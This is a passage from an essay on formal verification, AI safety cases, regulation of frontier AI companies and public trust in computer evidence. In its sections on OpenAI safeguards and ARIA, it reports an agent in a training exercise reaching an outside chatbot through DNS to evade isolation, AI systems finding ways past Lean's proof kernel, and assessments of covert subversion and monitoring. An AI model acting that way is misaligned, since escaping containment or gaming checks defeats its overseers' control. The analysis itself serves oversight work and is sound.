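Developers have also applied these methods to the software around the models. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. With a couple of short prompts, he got 16 proposed fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but note that a run like this doesn't show that the code is correct, since the proofs are only about the model's own formal version of the code. They work for a company that sells verification,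 so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but their logic is right. The Anthropic and Theorem project avoids this particular gap by reasoning directly about the compiled program.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream, and he is very optimistic about it. But hearing that a system is formally verified still gives him little confidence that it is correct, because people mean so many different things by the phrase.

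### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, 17 researchers proposed a way to get from proofs like these to the safety of powerful AI. The lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was David Dalrymple, known as davidad, and the others included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known people in the field. They want every high-stakes AI system to come with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
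- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right

An AI system could, for example, propose a plan for running a power grid, and a *gatekeeper* program would let the plan through only if it came with a proof. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a less than one in a million chance of a power cut. This approach doesn't require proving anything about the inside of a large neural network.

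One of the competition's benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, is a small version of the scheme. Its network steers a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The safety specification is *stability*, meaning that the quadrotor returns to a steady state after a disturbance. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, much like the one Maurer used to show that his sorting program stops. But the world model is a small neural network, which the designers trained to approximate the equations of flight. So the theorem is about that approximation and doesn't show how a real drone would behave in a gust of wind.

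The full proposal is a research plan. Nobody seems to have carried it out for a general-purpose AI system, and the proposal's critics doubt that anybody can.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the idea in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024). He argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world, where at best they will get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. This extends Fetzer's argument from the computer to everything it affects.

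Dickson then considers the threats that worry people most, such as an AI system that designs a pathogen or manipulates people. Proving that a molecule is harmless would require a far better model of the human body than biologists have, along with detailed measurements to start it from. He doubts that AI progress will supply such models before the dangerous systems arrive. He also points out that a proof about a physical device is useful only while the device matches its description, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

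Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that engineers don't need to predict everything to restrict what a machine can do. He and Max Tegmark had argued in 2023 that provable safety is the only path to controllable superhuman AI. Engineers already build reliable devices out of unreliable matter by using simple designs with wide margins. Similarly, nobody can prove which DNA sequences are harmless, but the makers of a DNA synthesis machine could aim to prove that it produces only sequences on an approved list, without needing a model of the human body.

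Nora Ammann, another co-author, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (January 2025). She accepts that any guarantee is relative to a world model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be complete to be useful. It can include explicit uncertainty, and the proof can cover the whole range of possibilities. She also thinks the approach suits limited tasks in well-understood settings much better than it suits general-purpose AI systems.

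These replies answer Dickson's claim that proofs can't help in the physical world, much as Barwise answered Fetzer, but they don't fully answer Dickson's second point. With an approved list for the DNA machine, the hard part is writing the specification, since a biologist still has to decide what goes on the list. The list would also have to be short, which would make the machine much less useful for research.

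Allowing for more uncertainty makes a guarantee harder to prove. If a drone's world model permits only light winds, the proof will be easy but won't cover a storm, while no flight plan will pass if the model permits any wind. A useful guarantee needs a model wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough for something to be provable, and people are much better at building such models for power grids than for persuasion or disease. Putting a probability in the theorem doesn't help much because, as with the infusion pump, the larger doubt is about whether the proof's assumptions are true.

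So Dickson seems right about the most frightening cases, and Omohundro and Ammann about many of the others.

### How ARIA changed course

The proposal's largest practical test is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. Under the original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to help build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

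The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled a funding round for teams that would have trained specialized AI systems to write the models and proofs. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon be able to do much of this work anyway. Applications were about to close, and he thought he probably wouldn't select any of the teams, so he agreed when a colleague suggested stopping.

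ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. It let existing projects of this kind finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to rapid progress, which had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA had planned to offer a safer way of deploying AI than a general chatbot. But a gatekeeper protects only against AI systems whose owners use it, so it does little good if anyone can get an equally capable model without one.

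Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the overall change. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million meant for training AI systems into tools that any AI system can use. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely in the time available, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. A call that closed in July offered money to teams that would build and verify security-critical components and to teams that would attack those components.

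Neither reason is one of Dickson's objections. ARIA doesn't claim to have found that world models are too hard to build, and it still hopes to reach power grids, medical devices and epidemiology. But it has moved to the area where his objections are weakest, because a world model for software mostly describes a processor and an operating system, which people designed and can specify. There is also evidence that proofs help there. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which experts mounted sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter, and verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood them. For some scientific models, where causes are uncertain, the thesis suggests checking that a model is consistent rather than correct, a much weaker goal that Dickson would probably accept.

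The thesis is also more cautious than the 2024 proposal about how far proofs can replace trust in AI systems. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects that people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they must understand and audit. AI systems will help write those too, and she leaves open how much the programme can gain from AI systems that turn out to be unreliable or badly aligned. In 2025 Dalrymple recommended the programme's tools to AI companies, partly because a trusted kernel is much harder for a model to cheat than ordinary tests. He was probably right about that, although AI systems found several ways past Lean's kernel the following summer.

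## How officials judge safety claims from AI companies

Officials judge an AI company's safety claims mostly from documents the company wrote and tests it ran or arranged. The main laws on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, don't require developers to provide mathematical proofs. They also don't specify when a proof could replace a test, whereas DO-333 does for aircraft software.

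### What the law requires

The European Union asks the most of AI developers. Its AI Act requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by attacking them, to reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and access to the model. Developers can rely on the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply, although following it isn't conclusive evidence.

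Companies that sign the code agree to identify systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the AI Office. In the report, the company has to justify releasing the model and give the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report therefore contains much of what a safety case does, even if the company doesn't arrange it as claims, arguments and evidence. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to defend them.

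The code's preamble says that if a company can demonstrate equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, its method merits "consideration for wider adoption". A company could argue for a proof on that basis, but it couldn't know in advance how much credit the proof would get, which was the complaint about aircraft software before 2011.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is narrower. According to the news site TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also describe any use of outside assessors, but they don't have to use them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that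 advertised a safety proof it didn't have, as VIPER's promoters did, could face a penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Britain set up its AI Security Institute as a research body. It tests models by agreement with the companies and has no power to block a release. Its researchers have sketched what safety cases for AI might look like, but no company has to submit one.

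One document can address several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and European rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also draws on both in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

The US government has relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a self-regulatory plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

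The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The dates are also in an odd order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor would presumably check. A lack of agreed criteria delayed the Darlington nuclear plant, but under the accord nothing has to wait for the audit.

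### What OpenAI's safety cases rest on

OpenAI has started to use the language of safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

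OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), goes through it in detail. A model passes through three stages, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | researchers, inside a sealed environment | isolation and monitoring |
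| Internal deployment | staff, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | the public | alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

*Alignment* here means the model behaves as its developers intend, and a *classifier* is a program that flags dangerous requests or actions. The evidence, none of which is formal proof, consists of behavioural tests, replays of past coding sessions, monitoring records, and attacks in which OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the isolation.

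Some AI safety claims could be proved and checked by machine. OpenAI has a central "Control Room" that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. The delay arises because the system stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them constantly. In a simplified version, a server may produce output only while it holds a permission less than 35 seconds old, and nobody grants permissions after a halt order at time h. Output at h + 35 or later would need a permission granted after h, and there are none, so all output has stopped by h + 35.

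A kernel could check that argument, and the trusted base could be fairly small. OpenAI stops the output in the system that runs the models, so the limit doesn't depend on the programs individual researchers write. The proof would still assume that every route to the model's output checks for permission and that the clocks agree.

An incident on September 20 suggests that such a proof might be worth little on its own. An agent in a training exercise sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A theorem about the Control Room would cover only the last 35 seconds of that time. A theorem that the environment blocks outside connections might not have helped either, since someone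 could have proved it from a model of the network that left out DNS.

People at least know how to define isolation. OpenAI relies on it most during research, because the company doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm given current knowledge. Once staff use the model for real work, alignment and monitoring largely replace isolation. The safety case therefore relies more on claims that nobody can formalize just as the model gets access to more things it could damage.

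### Who reviews the evidence

Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Outside organizations also test the most capable models before release. The company itself decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and it can stop a training run or withhold a model if it isn't.

On November 16 OpenAI went further and signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. METR will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

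- Training did not reward *subversion*, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims look like the middle steps of a safety case, and they are much closer to what people care about than any theorem so far. But all four could be true of an unsafe model. The model could behave well in every test and attempt subversion for the first time next month, and "could detect" doesn't specify how often a monitor would miss it. To connect the claims to safety, somebody has to argue that the tests resemble future use, which is the side-claim that Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to write down.

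Apollo can see selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

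Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He seems right on both counts. The rule that lets Apollo report a refusal is valuable because it shows readers where evidence is missing. But an official may still receive a conclusion without the evidence for it and have to decide whether to trust Apollo, whereas she could have someone else check a published Lean proof.

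Financial interests complicate that trust. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of the four assessors, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is independent, but the possibility of being bought by a client could still create a conflict of interest for an assessor. OpenAI's terms include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off" periods.

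Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one to support independent safety assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors.

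Standards for auditors can exclude incompetent ones, but a qualified auditor may still be lenient in order to be hired again. Officials could remove that incentive by choosing the auditor and charging the company. Switzerland did something similar after its voting scandal, when the Federal Chancellery took over commissioning the examinations. This would be harder in AI because few organizations have the skills to do the audits. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European code requires a company to use independent outside evaluators unless it can't appoint a qualified one or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. A company could therefore use a shortage of qualified evaluators to avoid outside evaluation.

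Government evaluators also face pressures. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If the same administration negotiates voluntary pledges with the companies, it has a political interest in showing that the pledges work.

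### A theorem about encryption

In one case from cryptography, officials responded within weeks to machine-checked results from an AI company. Unreleased Claude models found several results on *lattice cryptography*, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, 2026, and published four papers on November 30, with proofs checked in Lean.

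Lattice methods hide a secret behind equations that contain small errors. For example, someone picks a secret number s from 0 to 16, multiplies it by 3, adds a small error, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 17. If s is 5 and the error is 1, the published number is 16. Anyone can try all 17 possible secrets, but with hundreds of unknown numbers, nobody has a practical method for finding them. To save space, the common standards use *structured* lattices, in which one row of coefficients generates many others by a fixed pattern.

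Anthropic's main theorem is that a quantum computer can exploit this pattern when the problem is large enough. If the number of patterned blocks is fixed and each has size n, the attack takes about n^(c log₂ n) steps for some constant c. As n grows, this increases far more slowly than the exponential number of steps that cryptographers had expected.

The theorem doesn't say whether anyone's messages are at risk, because that depends on the constant. The two US standards in question, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both use n = 256. Since log₂ 256 = 8, the formula gives

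256^(8c) = 2^(64c).

For illustration, if c were 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps, or about 18 billion billion, which would be alarming. If c were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, which no machine will ever perform. The theorem has the same form in both cases, and a kernel would accept a correct proof of either.

So people had to estimate how much computation the new attack would need. A panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had formed days earlier, amid rumours that AI companies had found ways to break widely used encryption (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which the panel published on November 30, judged that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the new attack to break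 the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation, and even they are far out of reach.

The panel also had to decide how much the growth rate matters. In the formula, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent from 64c to 81c, or about 27%, whereas the exponent of an exponential attack would double. Larger blocks would therefore add much less security than people had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding more blocks. Because the theorem is about the general problem, a person needs to know how the standards work to see this.

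Lean could not help with the panel's forecast either. The panel thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the resources needed to break real systems. It advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources. It also recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, designing systems so that a broken method is easy to replace, and standardizing alternatives based on different mathematics.

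The Lean proofs showed that the theorems follow from their definitions, provided that the kernel is sound. This may have saved the panel weeks of checking, though the panel never mentions Lean in its statement. A day later, Ryan (2026) still wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Anthropic "claims" its algorithms are more efficient. Ryan works for Trail of Bits, the firm that found the mismatch in Lean's compiled code, and spent most of the article on what the results mean for people who use the standards.

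In one case where no theorem was possible, the panel relied on Anthropic's word that it had found no better attack on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. The panel took this, together with the papers that strengthen the theory behind those systems, as meaningful evidence that the systems are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence when people have searched harder, so the panel asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Apollo will face the same difficulty when it reports that its tests found no subversion.

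On December 3, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US encryption standards, wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It urged organizations to move to them faster, starting with high-risk systems, and called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. Ryan had told people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing methods in a hurry could weaken their security. This doesn't conflict with NIST's advice, which is for organizations that haven't finished switching. Neither recommendation follows from a theorem, because both weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting.

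### Why this case was easier

Cryptographers could judge the attack without access to Claude. NIST had published exact specifications of its standards, so it was clear what an attacker would have to break. Experts outside Anthropic already agreed on the relevant definitions and had spent years studying such attacks. Anthropic also had little reason to hide an unfavourable answer, because the standards weren't its product.

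NIST also had the authority to withdraw a standard if the panel had found a practical attack, and browser makers would have had a strong reason to follow. ARIA lowered its hopes for gatekeepers partly because international agreement to use them had become less likely, and other proofs, too, are useful only if someone is willing to act on them. The White House accord creates no legal duty to act if an auditor finds that a model is unsafe. The European Commission has firmer powers, but it would have to be willing to use them against some of the world's largest companies.

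An AI safety claim usually lacks a public specification. The companies write the documents that define acceptable risk, and a company that also writes the formal specification can choose one that its system already meets. Officials who wrote the specification themselves would be less likely to choose an easy target, but they know less about the system and might require something irrelevant or soon out of date. The European code requires every signatory to consider certain named risks but lets each company set and defend its own thresholds, so a company can still choose a lenient one.

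A better arrangement for proofs might be to publish the specification before the proof and pay outsiders to find dangerous systems that still meet it, just as the sorting program that returns nothing meets its specification. But some specifications contain secrets, such as the exact layout of a company's defences. For those, officials and the public would have to rely on a smaller group of reviewers with clearance.

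### Is it the same system?

Even a perfect proof about an AI system helps only if the company runs that same system. The usual way to check this is with a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one number in a model changes its hash, so an inspector can tell whether the model on a server is the approved one by comparing their hashes.

The comparison is easy to evade if the company's own software reports the hash. Some processors can instead sign a statement of what they have loaded, which moves the trust from the AI company to the chip maker. An inspector must also reach enough servers. Suppose a company runs a different model on 1% of them and the inspector checks 100 at random. The chance of missing all the altered ones is

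0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

With 300 checks it falls to about 5%. This assumes that the company can't predict which servers the inspector will choose.

A matching hash also identifies only the files it covers. The same model can behave differently with different instructions, more computing time, new tools or another filter. OpenAI notes that research may use larger setups than the public gets, such as the ten thousand agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. An approval based on tests of one agent would be weak evidence about ten thousand. To address this problem, the European code calls for companies to consider the surrounding software and computing resources as well as the model. A regulator who wanted to rely on a proof would need a fingerprint of the whole setup. Even then, different hardware can round numbers differently, as the networks that fooled verifiers showed.

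### When the model changes

Companies often update their models, and more training can change every number in a model, so a proof about the old numbers no longer applies. Under the European code, a company must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and again when certain changes occur, with lighter tests at other points. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the assessment that are still appropriate. It must also review its general framework at least every 12 months, or sooner after events such as a serious incident.

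These rules are reasonable for tests, but they leave the company to decide which parts of an assessment still apply. The exemption for a "similarly safe" model is also weak if similarity depends on benchmark scores, which can miss rare but dangerous failures.

Proofs about the software around the model can remain valid when the company replaces the model, which gives them an advantage. For example, a proof that a secret key can't leak still holds after the change if it covers any text a model might produce. The company has to redo the proof only when the surrounding software changes, and AI systems have made redoing it much easier. Officials could require a developer to rerun such proofs automatically before every update and to block the update if any proof fails.

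But an automatic check tests the new system against the old specification. A model with new abilities may find a route that the specification left out, like DNS in September, and every proof would still pass. Officials would therefore need people to review the specification whenever a model's abilities change substantially. This review takes time, and the company that made the model, which most wants to release it, is usually the first to know what it can do.

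## What the public needs in order to rely on proofs it cannot read

Officials can hire experts and demand documents, but a patient connected to an infusion pump can do neither, and she will never read its specification. There are two main views on how people like her can reasonably rely on expert checking. One is that anyone must be able to check the essential steps without being an expert, as Germany's constitutional court ruled for elections. The other is that people need good evidence about which experts to trust, a view whose best-known advocate is probably the philosopher Onora O'Neill.

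### The German voting machines

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only electronically and added them up at the end of the day. Two voters complained, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional. The election result stood because nobody had shown that the machines had miscounted any votes, as EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009) reports.

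Under the court's test, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". An on-screen confirmation isn't enough, because the voter can't see what the machine has stored. A printed total isn't enough either. If 500 people vote and the machine reports 500 votes, officials know it counted the right number of votes, but not whether it assigned them to the right candidates.

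The court's main reason was that a parliament gets its authority from the election. Voters therefore have to be able to check for themselves that the election was correct, and a government's assurance isn't enough. The court also thought software especially risky because one error or act of tampering can affect every machine that runs it, while forging paper ballots on that scale takes a lot of effort and is likely to be discovered.

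The government had relied on a federal institute's tests of sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to publish the reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets. The court said that even publishing the reports and the source code would have contributed little, because only specialists can evaluate them and the tests take place long before anyone votes.

The court did not ban voting computers. A machine could, for instance, print each vote on paper for the voter to check, and officials could keep the paper for a recount.

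A machine-checked proof that the counting software is correct would not pass this test by itself. It would be much better evidence than tests on sample machines, but it shares two weaknesses with published source code: only specialists can judge it, and it concerns a program rather than what happened in a particular polling station on election day. The court left open whether some other technical method might satisfy the constitution. Cryptographic proofs like those in the Swiss system come closer, because they concern the votes people actually cast. But for a while the Swiss verification program did not check the right thing, and a voter still needs an expert to tell her whether it does.

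The test would be far too strict for most technology. Nobody could fly if every passenger had to be able to check the autopilot. The court tied the test to elections and accepts exceptions even there, such as postal voting, which lets more people take part. The paper record is the part of the ruling most worth copying elsewhere, because it provides evidence that doesn't come from the computer. People can use such a record to find the errors that remain, even where a proof has made them rarer.

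### Trust in the right people

O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people should trust only those who deserve it, and that aiming for more trust is a mistake. They therefore need ways to tell whether somebody is honest, competent and reliable at a particular task.

She doubts that publishing more information achieves this. Most people can't assess large numbers of documents, and openness is a poor defence against someone willing to deceive. In later talks she recommended that institutions give people evidence they can use and make themselves vulnerable if they fail, like a shop that takes back anything a customer doesn't want.

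By this standard, a company that posts a 13-million-line proof has been open but has given a layperson almost no basis for trust. A large public reward for anyone who breaks the guarantee would give her a better one, because she can understand the offer without understanding the proof, and the company would lose money if it were wrong.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often adopt strict numerical rules in response to outsiders' distrust, not because the numbers lead to better decisions. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed standard methods for weighing the costs and benefits of dams and canals when railways, power companies and rival agencies were contesting its projects. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more on their own judgement.

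Proof assistants fit Porter's account quite well, since their great attraction is that nobody has to trust the author. But even with a strict rule, someone has to decide what goes into it. The Corps had to decide what counted as a benefit, just as a proof's author has to choose the specification. An outsider who sees an exact figure, or a proof that a kernel has accepted, may not realize that anybody exercised judgement.

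### When courts presume that the computer is right

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when people are expected to accept computer output they can't examine. Self-employed subpostmasters run most Post Office branches, and from 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing amount from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them.

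Some of those shortfalls existed only in the software. One bug came to light in 2015 in the Scottish town of Dalmellington. Someone recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash pressed Enter several times because the screen seemed stuck, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts showed £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. A proof that every entry balances might well have succeeded despite this bug, because each repeated entry looked correct. To rule out the bug, the specification would also have had to require that the system record each delivery only once.

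Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required prosecutors in English courts to show that a computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the evidence. The Law Gazette recounts that the Post Office wanted to be rid of the rule because a prosecution could fail on its technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, according to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

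The presumption sounds reasonable because computers usually are right. But courts don't see a random sample of a computer's output. Suppose that an accounting system produces 100,000 branch accounts a year and wrongly shows a large shortfall in one out of every 10,000. That makes 10 false shortfalls. If theft causes another 10, then half of the people facing prosecution are innocent, even though 99.99% of the accounts are free of this error. (The figures are invented.)

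A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon's data, and some went to prison. Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the public inquiry, called the ordeal "disastrous", according to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The BBC lists abuse, financial ruin, divorce and alcoholism among the effects on subpostmasters and their families. The harm extended well beyond those convicted. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair puts redress at more than £1.2 billion for 9,100 people.

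The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions itself and failed to disclose problems it knew about. Section 69 was easier to satisfy than it sounds. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working. If the rule had survived, the Post Office might have found a witness to say the same about Horizon. Still, the rule would have given defence lawyers a reason to ask for the records, which prosecutors did not have to mention under the presumption.

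### Where reform stands

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, with replies due by April 15. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported requirements of this kind and thinks they will matter more as AI output and deepfakes reach the criminal courts (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

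By March the minister responsible, Baroness Levitt, seemed to prefer changing court procedure to changing the law. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but complained that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Parallel Parliament also has Lord Beamish's account of a case about Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon. The first Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome.

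The bill became law on April 29. Two days later the committee that writes the rules for criminal courts approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as encouraging compliance with conditions that already exist. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* mention "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to establish, in every case that uses a computer's output, that the computer was working correctly. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on October 5 and doesn't change the part on hearsay, where the proposed rules would have gone. So the presumption appears to have survived the scandal. The rest of the inquiry's report was late too. In mid-2026 Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet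 again* (2026) described even a September release as unlikely.

The committee has a point, because phone records, camera timestamps and bank statements all come from computers, and trials would take far longer if prosecutors had to prove that each one worked. One compromise would be for courts to ask for more proof only when the output is central to the case and the defendant disputes it. American judges have considered another, a proposed Rule 707, which would hold some machine output to the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the proposal in May 2026 and kept it back for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

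Formal proofs could help or hurt a defendant. If the Post Office had needed to produce a theorem about Horizon and state its assumptions, the defendant's expert would have known where to look for faults. But if courts presumed that "formally verified" software was right, she would be worse off than before, because the presumption would look scientific. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Even with a proof, the defence would need to read the specification and the assumptions, and see the records of what the system did.

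### Do labels and guarantees change trust?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust a system more when they hear that it comes with a machine-checked proof. The closest experiments are about certification labels and privacy guarantees.

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. In the survey, a certification label raised people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, in both high-stakes and low-stakes situations. Interviewees thought a label could address worries about privacy more easily than worries about how well the AI performs.

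Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *In Seal We Trust?*, an online experiment with several hundred people. Seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, but they raised it among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants understood seals for verification the least, yet verification was what they most wanted. If the same is true of proofs, a company could benefit a lot from calling its system "verified" even if the public didn't know what had been verified.

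The closest evidence on how the public responds to formal proofs comes from research on *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published statistics, usually by adding random noise. For *"I need a better description"*, Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people. People cared about the kinds of leak that the guarantee covers, and were more willing to share data when such leaks were less likely. But the descriptions that companies actually used gave people haphazard expectations, some of them wrong for the system in question, so two people could read about the same theorem and expect different protection.

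These studies can't show whether trust rose only where people had good reason for it, because the participants mostly responded to descriptions. Evidence from real products is discouraging. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) compared websites with and without privacy seals. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman argues that because TRUSTe checked very little, its seal appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

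Experiments in which people work with a real AI system support the same conclusion. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was correct.

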